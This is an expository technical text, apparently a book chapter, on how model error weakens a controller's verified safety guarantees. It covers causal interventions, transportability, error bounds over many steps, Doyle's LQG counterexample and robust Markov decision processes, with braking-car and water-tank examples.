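A leak in the water tank changes only the water-level equation in the tank's causal model, so the engineers can keep the rest. But the proof of a controller's guarantee may depend on that equation, so the guarantee can fail even when most of the model is still correct.

### Actions as interventions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define a structural causal model by four parts:

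- background variables U, whose causes lie outside the model
- variables V₁, …, Vₙ that the model explains
- a function vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, u) for each of these, which calculates its value from its direct causes paᵢ and the background variables
- a probability distribution over U

Each function in a causal model represents a mechanism that is assumed to stay the same unless someone intervenes on it. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

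In a simple example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The road surface is a background variable that determines the deceleration a under full braking, say 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. At speed v the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 400/12 ≈ 33 metres in the dry and 400/8 = 50 metres in the wet. The distance d from the obstacle at which braking begins also has a mechanism. When a person drives, d depends on the driver, who can see the road. When a controller takes over, its rule for choosing d replaces the driver's and the other mechanisms stay the same, so every control action is an intervention.

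This matters when a controller learns from recordings of people. Suppose 1,000 recorded stops come from cautious drivers, who brake earlier in the wet:

| Road | Recorded stops | Braking begins | Distance needed | Cars that stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 750 | 40 m before the obstacle | 33 m | All |
| Wet | 250 | 60 m before the obstacle | 50 m | All |

The recordings include the braking point and the outcome, but not the road surface. Every car that began braking at 40 metres stopped in time, so a program trained on the recordings would predict P(stop | d = 40) = 1. That prediction is correct for these drivers, but a controller that always brakes at 40 metres will hit the obstacle on every wet road, at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) ≈ 9 metres per second. If a quarter of the roads are wet, P(stop | do(d = 40)) is 0.75.

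Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but without the expert's knowledge, predicts a prize with certainty whichever box someone opens. If the model then picks a box itself, the real probability of a prize is one half. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that its choice of box is no evidence about where the prize is. This requires knowing the causal structure. If the model can see everything that guided the expert, ordinary prediction gives the same answer.

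Recording the road surface would therefore remove the ambiguity in the drivers' data, but the data would still have gaps. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) points out that a purely predictive model learns the right effects only if its data cover the relevant actions and states. No cautious driver ever braked at 40 metres in the wet, but the formula v²/(2a) gives the stopping distance for that case without a recording of it.

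Some additional information makes a controller perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, so on the road it brakes only if it is already braking. The paper also cites another group's simulated driving tests, in which a network with access to the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it. The network with access averaged more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though both numbers varied widely.

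Newer driving systems still have this problem to some degree. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed objects one at a time from what the planning network SparseDrive perceived, and measured how far the planned path moved. Objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. But in individual frames, removing the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as removing a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard accuracy scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem could not have been detected from those scores.

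### A proof for dry roads

A guarantee based on the braking car's invariant, d > v²/12, assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². At 20 metres per second, it requires a gap of just over 33 metres. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 33.3) ≈ 11.5 metres per second, about 42 kilometres per hour, with a third of its kinetic energy left.

Nearly all of the causal model is still correct. Stopping distance depends on speed and deceleration in the same way, and changing the deceleration from 6 to 4 gives the right gap for wet roads, v²/8. The guarantee fails because the controller keeps using the gap for dry roads, and it may measure nothing unusual until it has to brake hard.

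Which guarantees survive depends on how the environment changes. An assumption can fail, as when rain falls on a road that the engineers had assumed dry. Familiar conditions can also occur in new combinations, a variable or causal link that nobody modelled can appear, and other agents can respond to what the controller does.

### A new mix of known conditions

A worst-case guarantee still holds when the mix of conditions changes, as long as it covers every condition in the new mix. A car that always keeps a gap of more than v²/8 stops in time on both wet and dry roads, so how often it rains doesn't matter.

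Probabilistic guarantees depend on how often each condition occurs, but a causal model lets engineers recalculate them. Suppose tests show that emergency braking succeeds with probability 0.99 on dry roads and 0.90 on wet ones. If 10 percent of drives in one region are on wet roads, the overall probability of success is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.981. In a second region, where half of all drives are on wet roads, it is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.945. The failure rate almost triples, from 1.9 to 5.5 percent. If the specification requires a success probability of at least 0.98, the controller meets it only in the first region. Engineers can work this out without running braking tests in the second region, as long as they know what share of drives there are on wet roads.

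Pearl and Bareinboim call a result that carries over in this way transportable. Their formula for the simple case is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

where the star marks the new environment, x is the action (braking), y the outcome and z the condition (dry or wet). The effects under each condition come from the old environment, and the weights come from the new one.

A selection diagram shows when the formula applies. It is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a marker S pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two environments. For the car, a marker points at the road surface but not at braking success, which assumes that brakes work equally well on wet roads in both regions. If cars in the second region also have worn tyres, the assumption is false and 0.945 is too high. If every variable had a marker, the engineers could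 not assume that the regions share any mechanism, and no test result would carry over.

Identical statistics can require different calculations. Suppose the tests recorded whether the wipers were on, not whether the road was wet, and that in the first region the two always coincided. In the second region, the wipers are on during half of all drives. If this is because it rains more there, the correct answer is 0.945. If it rains no more than in the first region, but the cars have sensors that switch the wipers on in light mist, the correct answer is still 0.981. The wiper statistics are the same in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing why the wipers are on. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point about patients, with age in place of rain and language skills in place of wipers.

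The formula also fails if the action affects the condition. Hard braking heats the brakes, so engineers who weight their results by brake temperature need the temperatures during hard braking, not those of cars in general. For more complicated diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim use a set of rules called the do-calculus. An effect is transportable exactly when these rules can rewrite it so that the markers appear only in quantities measurable in the new environment without experiments.

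### One altered mechanism

When a single mechanism changes, a guarantee survives if its proof doesn't use that mechanism. For example, a proof that the engine cannot push the car above 20 metres per second doesn't depend on the brakes, so it still holds in the rain. A guarantee also survives if its proof allowed for a range of behaviour that includes the new behaviour. If the engineers had assumed only that the car decelerates at 4 m/s² or more, they would have required the longer gap from the start. Other guarantees that rely on the mechanism are no longer proven, although the engineers can reuse the parts of the proofs that don't involve it.

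The difficulty of repairing a causal model depends largely on whether anyone knows what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) consider a delivery rover with a model built for cities with a temperate climate. Friction or visibility may differ elsewhere. They represent such a change as an intervention that alters the probabilities for one variable and leaves the model's other factors unchanged. If the rover knows which change has occurred, it substitutes the new factor and plans as usual.

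If the controller doesn't know which change has occurred, it has to estimate its state and the change together, because the same observation can have several explanations. A rover that has made less progress than expected may be on slippery ground, or its estimate of its starting point may have been wrong. With 1,000 possible states and 50 possible changes, it has to track the probability of each of 50,000 combinations. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the expected reward remains piecewise linear and convex in these probabilities, a property that standard planning algorithms rely on. The designers must still supply the set of possible changes in advance, and the result concerns expected reward, so it does not show that the rover stays safe while it works out what has changed.

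Separate mechanisms can also make relearning faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of two variables, one of which causes the other. After an intervention on the cause, a model with the arrow pointing from cause to effect adapts faster by a large factor. It only has to relearn the distribution of the cause, whereas a model with the arrow reversed has to relearn both the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect.

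### A new variable or causal link

On a long descent, a car's brakes heat up and lose power. A model in which deceleration depends only on the road surface cannot represent this effect. Engineers who notice the weaker braking might lower the model's deceleration value from 6 to 5, but the new value would only be correct for a few bends. They need to add brake temperature as a variable, and link past braking to present deceleration through it.

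Transportability offers little help here, because it starts from a diagram that both environments share. Pearl and Bareinboim note that one can start from the new environment's diagram instead, but then someone must already know that diagram. Their theory excludes some structural differences, such as a reversed causal direction. Better probabilities don't help either, because calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent, as Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*.

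A worst-case bound can hold even for causes that nobody thought of. If the proof assumes a deceleration of at least 4 m/s² and hot brakes still deliver 4.5 m/s², the car stops in time even if the engineers never considered temperature. But they could not have justified the bound by going through the known causes of weak braking, because heat was not on their list. They would have needed to measure braking on long descents or leave a margin that happened to be large enough.

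### Other agents who respond

Suppose the engineers adapt to rain by increasing the car's gap from 33 to 50 metres. In their recordings, which all come from cars with the shorter gap, other drivers rarely pulled in ahead. More drivers pull into a 50-metre gap, and each one leaves the car with a gap well below what it needs.

A model can include such a response as one more mechanism, in which the number of drivers cutting in depends on the gap. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A passive model, which predicts other drivers without considering the car's own plan, either averages over everything the car might do or ignores the interaction. Conditioning predictions on the car's action is an improvement, but Ma and colleagues caution that it does not by itself identify how people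 would respond to an action that nobody took. For example, recordings of how drivers respond to 33-metre gaps contain very little information about how they would respond to 50-metre gaps.

Drivers may also learn that the automated car always gives way, and start to cut into gaps they would once have left alone. The controller's behaviour has then changed the mechanism by which drivers respond, which breaks the rule that an intervention on one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite work showing that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that the process contains no agents.

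Probabilities estimated under an earlier controller therefore don't survive this kind of change, but guarantees that hold against every permitted behaviour do. Cleaveland and colleagues' strategy for avoiding another aircraft works whatever that aircraft does within its manoeuvring limits, whether its pilot is indifferent, learning or hostile. Such limits are hard to set on a road. If other drivers may pull in at any distance and stop dead, no gap is large enough. Designers have to exclude some behaviour to prove anything, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about how people drive.

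### Do robust agents need causal models?

Richens and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with a wide enough range of environmental changes must have learned a causal model. This applies even to a controller whose designers trained it in many conditions to avoid needing such a model. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. They consider local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions occurs with some probability and the agent knows which mixture is in force.

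They prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and at δ = 0 the reconstruction is exact.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's prediction changes. The numbers below come from a small example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), applied here to a system that predicts whether a road is icy. Suppose freezing weather makes the road icy with an unknown probability p above one half. When the experimenters impose freezing weather, the best prediction is ice. They then clear the road in some cases, so that freezing weather applies in only a fraction q of cases and the probability of ice is p·q. The best prediction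 switches to "no ice" when p·q falls below one half. If the agent switches at q = 5/7, then p must be 0.7. By repeating this for other variables and values, the experimenters recover the whole model.

The theorem requires the agent to do well under all mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, which is far more than any road test covers. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal part of the model. The theorem also requires the best choice to depend on the conditions, since otherwise a single fixed policy would be enough. It holds for almost all environments, with rare exceptions where the effects cancel exactly.

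The result assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its score by way of the environment, which excludes controllers. Someone who predicts ice meets this premise, but a car that brakes does not. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that do affect their environment. In the example paper, however, the reconstruction algorithm does not recover the probabilities for variables that the decision affects directly, which for a car would include its deceleration.

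A second theorem concerns new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a depot and then a charging point. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

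√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals, and the agent's choices indicate which goal it is more likely to achieve. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the observer can estimate a transition probability of 0.1 to within about 0.045. For a transition probability of 0.001, the possible error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned how often its brakes fail, if failures are rare enough.

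The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a car that a crash can permanently wreck. Transition probabilities must also stay constant, so the theorem covers new goals but not new environments. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Their agent can pursue any goal without knowing which of two variables that change in the same step causes the other, but it would need to know this to predict the effect of an outside change to one of them.

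### Why a causal model is not enough

Both theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must have learned a model, but not that an agent with such a model has those abilities. Richens and Everitt also prove a conditional converse. If a causal model includes all common causes of its variables, someone who has the model and knows which mechanisms have changed, and how, can calculate the best policy for the new conditions. Small errors in the model then cause only proportionally small regret.

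The car on the wet road has a nearly perfect causal model but meets none of the other conditions. Nobody has updated its deceleration to 4 m/s² or recalculated the gap. Even if someone did, hot brakes or drivers who have learned to cut in might not correspond to any intervention on the model's variables. Low regret is also weaker than a safety guarantee, because regret is an average. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips can score almost as well as the best one, even though it violates the specification "never hit anything".

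Madapathi tested how much causal structure helps planners avoid unsafe actions in small simulated systems. The planners predicted the results of several possible actions three steps ahead and rejected any that looked unsafe. Madapathi compared a model with separate mechanisms to three models without them, and scored their violation rates on a scale where 0 is the rate for a planner with the true equations and 1 is the rate for a planner that expects nothing to change. For actions on two variables at once, which never occurred in training, the causal model scored 0.18 on systems with ten variables, and the best alternative scored 0.28. Giving the causal model the true causal graph lowered its score only to 0.16, because it still had to learn the functions from noisy data. When it also had to find its own variables, it scored 0.73, worse than any of the alternatives. An earlier version of the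 study reported a 36-fold safety improvement, but Madapathi withdrew the claim after discovering that the model described as causal had learned a graph with no arrows.

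## How fast does a guarantee weaken as the model gets worse?

A tank with m = 10 litres and T = 0.5 seconds contains 9.9 litres. The proved rule allows a net inflow of up to (10 − 9.9)/0.5 = 0.2 litres per second, which would bring the level to 10 litres by the next decision. If the controller chooses that maximum and an unmodelled pipe adds another 0.1 litres per second, the level rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 litres, to 10.05. This violates the proved property 0 ≤ x ≤ m, even though the controller followed its rule.

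Any unmodelled inflow, however small, has this effect if the controller fills the tank as far as the rule allows. If m is a mark slightly below the brim, though, the excess stays small. At 10.05 litres the rule requires f ≤ (10 − 10.05)/0.5 = −0.1, which cancels the inflow from the extra pipe, so the level stops rising. In general, an unmodelled inflow of d litres per second never takes the level above m + d·T, as long as the drain can remove that much water. This guarantee is weaker than the original and needs its own proof from a model that includes the pipe. Engineers who expect such a pipe can also tighten the rule beforehand.

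A false assumption may also do no harm. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a one-litre tank whose controller made a decision every two seconds. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 litres per second lasted for one control period, but the level was low enough for the controller to drain the tank in time. They add that the error must have some limit, because no controller can guarantee safety if the real system may deviate arbitrarily far from the model between two measurements.

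### Small errors over many steps

In a probabilistic model, ε is an upper limit on the model's error in a single step from any state. For a given state and action, this error is the total variation distance between the model's probability distribution over next states and the real environment's. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. For example, if the model gives a normal tank a 0.20 chance of becoming high and the real chance is 0.21, the distance is 0.01.

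Over n steps, the probability of any event then changes by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Abate, Redig and Tkachev (2013), in *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation*, prove this with a technique called coupling. Suppose the model and the real system run side by side from the same state. Their distributions over the next state overlap by at least 1 − ε, so one can draw the two next states together so that they coincide with at least that probability, while each still follows its own distribution. If they coincide, the same argument applies to the next step. The two runs therefore stay identical for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and an event can occur in one but not the other only if they have separated. If the limit on the error varies from step to step, the product of the factors 1 − εₖ replaces the power.

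Adding up the errors gives nε, which is nearly the same bound when nε is small. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* why this sum becomes far too pessimistic as n grows. It adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1.

A controller that decides ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. The table shows how many percentage points of safety the model error can cost:

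| ε per step | One minute | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.06 | 3.5 | 58 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.6 | 30 | More than 99.9 |
| One in 10,000 | 5.8 | 97 | Practically 100 |

If a controller is safe for an hour with probability 0.999 in the model, the guarantee falls to about 0.964 when ε is one in a million and to less than 0.03 when ε is one in ten thousand.

Errors this small can be impractical to measure. For the guarantee to weaken by at most one percentage point in an hour, ε has to be below about 0.28 in a million. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error that small takes about three trillion observations, which would take some 10,000 years to collect at ten per second. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes fewer observations, but still millions.

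No tighter bound is possible when only the size of the model's error is known. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) shows this with a system that never fails in the model but in reality fails with probability ε at each step. After n steps, the failure probability is 0 in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ in reality.

In most systems the guarantee weakens by less than the bound allows, because the loss depends on which probabilities are wrong. In the crude tank model with the states normal, high and overflow, a normal tank overflows within three steps with probability at most 0.071. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows this risk to rise by up to 0.030. If a normal tank becomes high with probability 0.21 instead of the model's 0.20, the risk rises by only 0.003. But if a normal tank overflows directly with probability 0.01 instead of the model's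 0, the risk rises by 0.024.

Bian and Abate found a similarly loose error bound in a weather model. They replaced its continuous humidity scale with 1,000 levels and calculated the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The simplified model gave 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer was 0.3658, so the actual error was about 0.0004.

How one measures ε also matters. Modellers often merge similar states into groups, but Bian and Abate show that comparing only the probabilities of moving between groups can hide a difference of any size. A group may contain a long chain of states in which each differs from the next by at most ε but the two ends have nothing in common. In the paper's example, one state is certain to lead to a goal within two steps, and a supposedly similar state never does.

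The distance between the model's runs and the real ones also limits how well an observer can detect the model's error. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the observer sees a run of the model or a run of the real system. Bian and Abate prove that the observer's best guess about which one it was is correct with probability one half plus half that distance. For an ε of one in a million and a run of one hour, that probability is at most 51.8 percent. An error that lowers the probability of safety by 3.5 percentage points can therefore be almost undetectable from an hour of data.

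### What the errors have to be like

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems and gives a similar formula in a footnote. According to the footnote, if a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps in a world model that is "wrong with probability at most ε per step", it will satisfy that specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

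The coupling argument supports this if the next step departs from the model with probability at most ε, whatever has happened so far. The errors don't have to be independent. But the footnote's wording also fits a weaker condition, in which each step considered on its own has probability at most ε of being wrong. Under that condition, the formula can overstate the probability of success. Suppose a fault occurs at exactly one of ten steps, each equally likely, and always violates the specification. Each step is wrong with probability 0.1, so the formula gives a success probability of at least 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, but the real probability is zero.

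The bound 1 − nε holds even under the weaker condition, but in this example it is zero. The two formulas give nearly the same result when nε is small. For an ε of one in a million and 36,000 steps, they give 0.9646 and 0.9640.

A lasting change in the environment causes more serious trouble, because the formula treats each step as a new chance of error. Suppose one tank in a thousand has an extra pipe that nobody modelled. The only random event is the choice of tank. For a tank picked at random, the model is wrong at any given step with probability 0.001, so over an hour the formula gives 0.999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Yet 99.9 percent of tanks behave as modelled for the whole hour. For the one tank with the pipe, the model is wrong at every step, so an ε of 0.001 is far too low.

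Changes can also begin during operation. If ε is an upper bound on the chance that a change begins at the next step, given that none has begun so far, the model still remains correct for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But engineers usually estimate ε from records of normal operation, which show how accurate the model was under the old conditions. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that observations can establish how well a model has predicted so far, but reveal little about its overall accuracy without assumptions about the environment.

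After the environment changes, the old ε no longer applies. If a model fitted to dry roads is off by 0.01 per step on wet ones, the possible loss exceeds 99 percentage points after 46 seconds at ten steps per second. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one.

### Guarantees for all time

A guarantee with no time limit can fail completely even when the model's error is tiny. In the model, Bian and Abate's system has probability 0 of ever failing. If the real system has any positive chance ε of failing at each step, its probability of ever failing is 1, because its chance of surviving n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, approaches zero as n grows. Making ε smaller only postpones the failure. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states that differ by at most ε per step. For every positive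 ε, the probabilities of eventually reaching the same goal from these states are 0, 1/2 and 1.

The delay may be long enough to make the eventual failure irrelevant. At ten steps a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per step means that failure takes about three years on average. If the chance is one in a trillion, the average is more than 3,000 years, and a machine has only a 0.3 percent chance of failing within ten years. For any fixed period, the loss shrinks smoothly to zero as ε does. Engineers who need ten safe years are therefore better off with a ten-year guarantee and a stated ε than with an unlimited guarantee that requires ε to be exactly zero.

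If the chance of disaster at each step always stays above some positive constant, however small, disaster is certain to happen eventually. If that chance falls quickly enough, the system may survive forever. For example, if the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. Engineers who keep correcting a system might reduce its risk fast enough, but nothing about a fixed model makes its errors shrink.

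Many proofs that a guarantee holds for all time rest on an invariant, which in a probabilistic model is a set of states that the system leaves with probability exactly zero. Henzinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a monitor should give extra weight to any observed exit from such a set, even if everything else fits the model. The exit may be harmless, but the model rules it out.

Tasks that end allow a better bound, even if their length isn't known in advance. If every run ends either in a disaster or in a state from which the disaster is impossible, the probability of disaster changes by at most ε times the expected number of steps. Spork and colleagues take this bound from earlier work in control theory and show that it is the best possible. For a landing that takes 600 steps on average, an ε of one in 100,000 changes the probability of disaster by at most 0.6 percentage points,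 even though some landings take much longer. But the model has to be exactly right about which states are safe for good. That is plausible for an aircraft that has landed and parked, but the bound doesn't apply if the model says a machine never fails and it sometimes does.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

In continuous systems, the effect of an error depends on whether the system amplifies it. Suppose the model is x′ = F(x) and the real system follows x′ = F(x) + w, where w is never larger than D. Both start in the same state, and r is the distance between their states at any later time. The error w pushes them apart at a rate of at most D, while the system's own motion may widen or narrow an existing gap.

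If the system widens gaps at a rate of at most L, then r′ ≤ L·r + D, which gives

r(t) ≤ (D/L)·(e^(Lt) − 1).

If it narrows gaps at a rate of at least λ, then r′ ≤ −λ·r + D, which gives

r(t) ≤ (D/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt)) ≤ D/λ.

A broom balanced on a fingertip is a system of the first kind, because a small tilt quickly becomes a large one. A cup of coffee is of the second kind, because it cools to room temperature even if it starts slightly hotter or colder. With a rate of 1 per second and D = 0.01, the bound for the first kind grows from about 1.5 after five seconds to about 220 after ten, while the bound for the second kind is just under 0.01 at both times.

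A better model helps the first kind of system only a little. If D is reduced from 0.01 to 0.001, the bound reaches 1.5 after about 7.3 seconds instead of about 5. Each further tenfold reduction in D adds another 2.3 seconds.

These are worst cases, and a careless analysis can apply the wrong one. Verifiers often work with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast F can change as x changes. The systems x′ = x and x′ = −x both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so both satisfy the exponential bound. But the second system's trajectories converge, and its error never exceeds 0.01. An engineer who uses only the Lipschitz constant would predict an error of up to 1.5 after five seconds and might abandon a good guarantee.

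The water tank lies between these two cases because its equation, x′ = f, does not depend on the level. An existing gap between the predicted and actual level neither grows nor shrinks, and an unmodelled inflow of 0.1 litres per second adds to the error at a constant rate. If the controller measured the level once and then calculated it from its own flows, it would be wrong by 6 litres after a minute. Because it measures again every half second, the error never exceeds 0.05 litres.

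Feedback can also stabilize a system that would otherwise amplify errors. The system x′ = x + u, where u is the controller's action, diverges if u is zero. If the controller chooses u = −2x, the system becomes x′ = −x, and trajectories converge. But if the actuator delivers only 40 percent of the commanded action, the system becomes x′ = x − 0.8x = 0.2x, and errors grow again. No constant D bounds this kind of actuator error over all states, because the missing action is proportional to x.

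In this example, the system remains stable as long as the actuator delivers more than half of what the controller commands. Engineers call this tolerance a stability margin. A proof that the model is stable does not by itself establish a margin, because the model assumes that the actuator delivers exactly what the controller commands.

### Doyle's counterexample

The best controller for a probabilistic model has some guarantee of performing decently when the model is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr point out that it falls short of the real optimum by at most twice the model's largest possible error in predicting a single controller's score. But this requires bounded scores and an error bound ε that holds in every state, and an actuator error that grows with the action can violate the second condition.

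In the 1970s, control engineers usually calculated optimal controllers with a method called LQG, after its three ingredients: linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. If such a controller can measure the whole state exactly, it has a guaranteed margin, meaning that the system remains stable as long as the actuator delivers more than half the commanded action, even if it delivers many times too much. Usually, though, the controller has only noisy measurements of part of the state, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model and corrects it after each measurement. The controller and filter together are provably stable if the system matches the model, but the question was whether they also had a guaranteed margin.

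John Doyle answered the question in 1978 in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, whose entire abstract reads "There are none." Doyle's example has only two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + noise
x₂′ = x₂ + u + noise

The controller can measure only x₁, and the measurement is noisy. The designer chooses a number q for how heavily deviations count compared with the effort of correcting them, and a number σ for how strong the disturbances are compared with the sensor noise. In the optimal design, the controller multiplies the estimated deviation by a gain of 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter multiplies the difference between the measured and predicted x₁ by a gain of 2 + √(4 + σ).

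Now let the real actuator deliver k times the commanded action, where the model assumes k = 1. The system can be stable only if

k < 1 + 1/(product of the two gains).

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 percent too strong or more than about 7 percent too weak. With q = σ = 9,996, both gains are 102, and the limits are about 0.01 percent too strong and 1 percent too weak. Both limits approach zero as q and σ increase, so however small a margin is required, some optimal LQG controller fails to achieve it.

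The weakness comes from the copy of the model inside the controller. When the real actuator pushes harder than it does in the copy, the controller misestimates the state and responds to the wrong estimate. High gains make that response stronger. They are optimal in the model because the copy is exact there and a strong response removes deviations quickly.

Every controller in Doyle's example is stable and optimal in the model, whatever the values of q and σ. A proof of either property therefore does not show whether a controller tolerates a 1 percent error or fails at a hundredth of a percent, so engineers have to calculate the margin separately for each design.

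## Can the error be allowed for in advance?

Engineers who know roughly how wrong a model may be can use robust verification, which means proving that the controller meets its specification in every environment in a stated set. The real environment then only has to belong to the set, which is a weaker assumption than matching one model exactly. Cleaveland and colleagues' proof about aircraft already had this form, since it covered every manoeuvre within the intruder's limits.

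For the water tank, the set contains every environment of the form x′ = f + w, where w is an unmodelled flow that may change at any moment but always lies between −D and D. The controller's rule becomes

f ≤ (m − x)/T − D.

Any flow that obeys this rule satisfies f + w ≤ (m − x)/T, so the original proof applies with f + w in place of f. For the tank with m = 10 litres, T = 0.5 seconds and D = 0.1 litres per second, the controller may choose at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 litres per second when the level is 9.9 litres. If it chooses that maximum and an unmodelled pipe adds another 0.1 litres per second, the level rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 litres and reaches exactly 10 litres, compared with 10.05 under the original rule.

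The repair slightly reduces the tank's usable capacity. If no extra water comes in, the tank stops filling at m − D·T = 9.95 litres, because at that level the rule permits no further net inflow. Even with D = 1, the tank would lose only half a litre of capacity. Above D = 1, the guarantee no longer holds, because the rule requires a full tank to drain at D litres per second and the drain can remove only 1. If D is 1.2, water can come in 0.2 litres per second faster than any controller can remove it. Even an empty tank may then overflow after 50 seconds, so no controller can be proved safe for longer than that.

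### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

In a probabilistic model, the uncertain quantities are the probabilities of the next states. A robust Markov decision process allows a set of probability distributions for each state and action. The simplest kind is an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit. The verifier calculates the risk for the worst case in that set.

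Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 at each step. Its risk of failing within ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If engineers know only that the probability is at most 0.03, the lowest bound they can guarantee is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) show how to do this for models with many states and actions. Journal versions of both followed in 2005. The calculation runs backwards from the end, as for the three-state tank, but each step also includes finding the worst distribution in the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that this extra search adds almost nothing to the computing time.

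The worst distribution is easy to find when the probabilities are given as intervals. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a procedure that gives every next state its minimum probability, then distributes the rest, starting with the worst state. Suppose a tank's next state is overflow with probability 0.05 to 0.20, high with probability 0.60 to 0.90, and normal with probability 0.05 to 0.30. The minimums add up to 0.70. Of the remaining 0.30, overflow gets 0.15, which brings it to its maximum, and high gets the other 0.15. The worst distribution is therefore 0.20 for overflow, 0.75 for high and 0.05 for normal.

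Allowing for uncertainty can change which action is best. In the three-state tank, when the level is high and one step is left, the controller should hold the valves, because holding fails with probability 0.10 and draining with probability 0.15. Suppose engineers have tested the drain thoroughly but know only that holding fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.20. A robust controller drains, because 0.15 is lower than the worst case of 0.20 for holding.

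The backwards calculation relies on an independence condition called rectangularity. The probabilities in one state must not restrict those in another, so that the verifier can look for the worst case in each state separately. Iyengar warns that this is not always appropriate. For example, a drone that flies at 10 metres per second through the air has to deliver a parcel one kilometre away and return. The wind blows steadily along the route at up to 5 metres per second, in an unknown direction. A headwind on the way out becomes a tailwind on the way back, so the trip takes at most 200 + 67 = 267 seconds. If the verifier treats the two legs as independent, it allows for a headwind on both and calculates a worst case of 400 seconds. With a battery that lasts 300 seconds, it would reject the mission even though the drone can always complete it in time.

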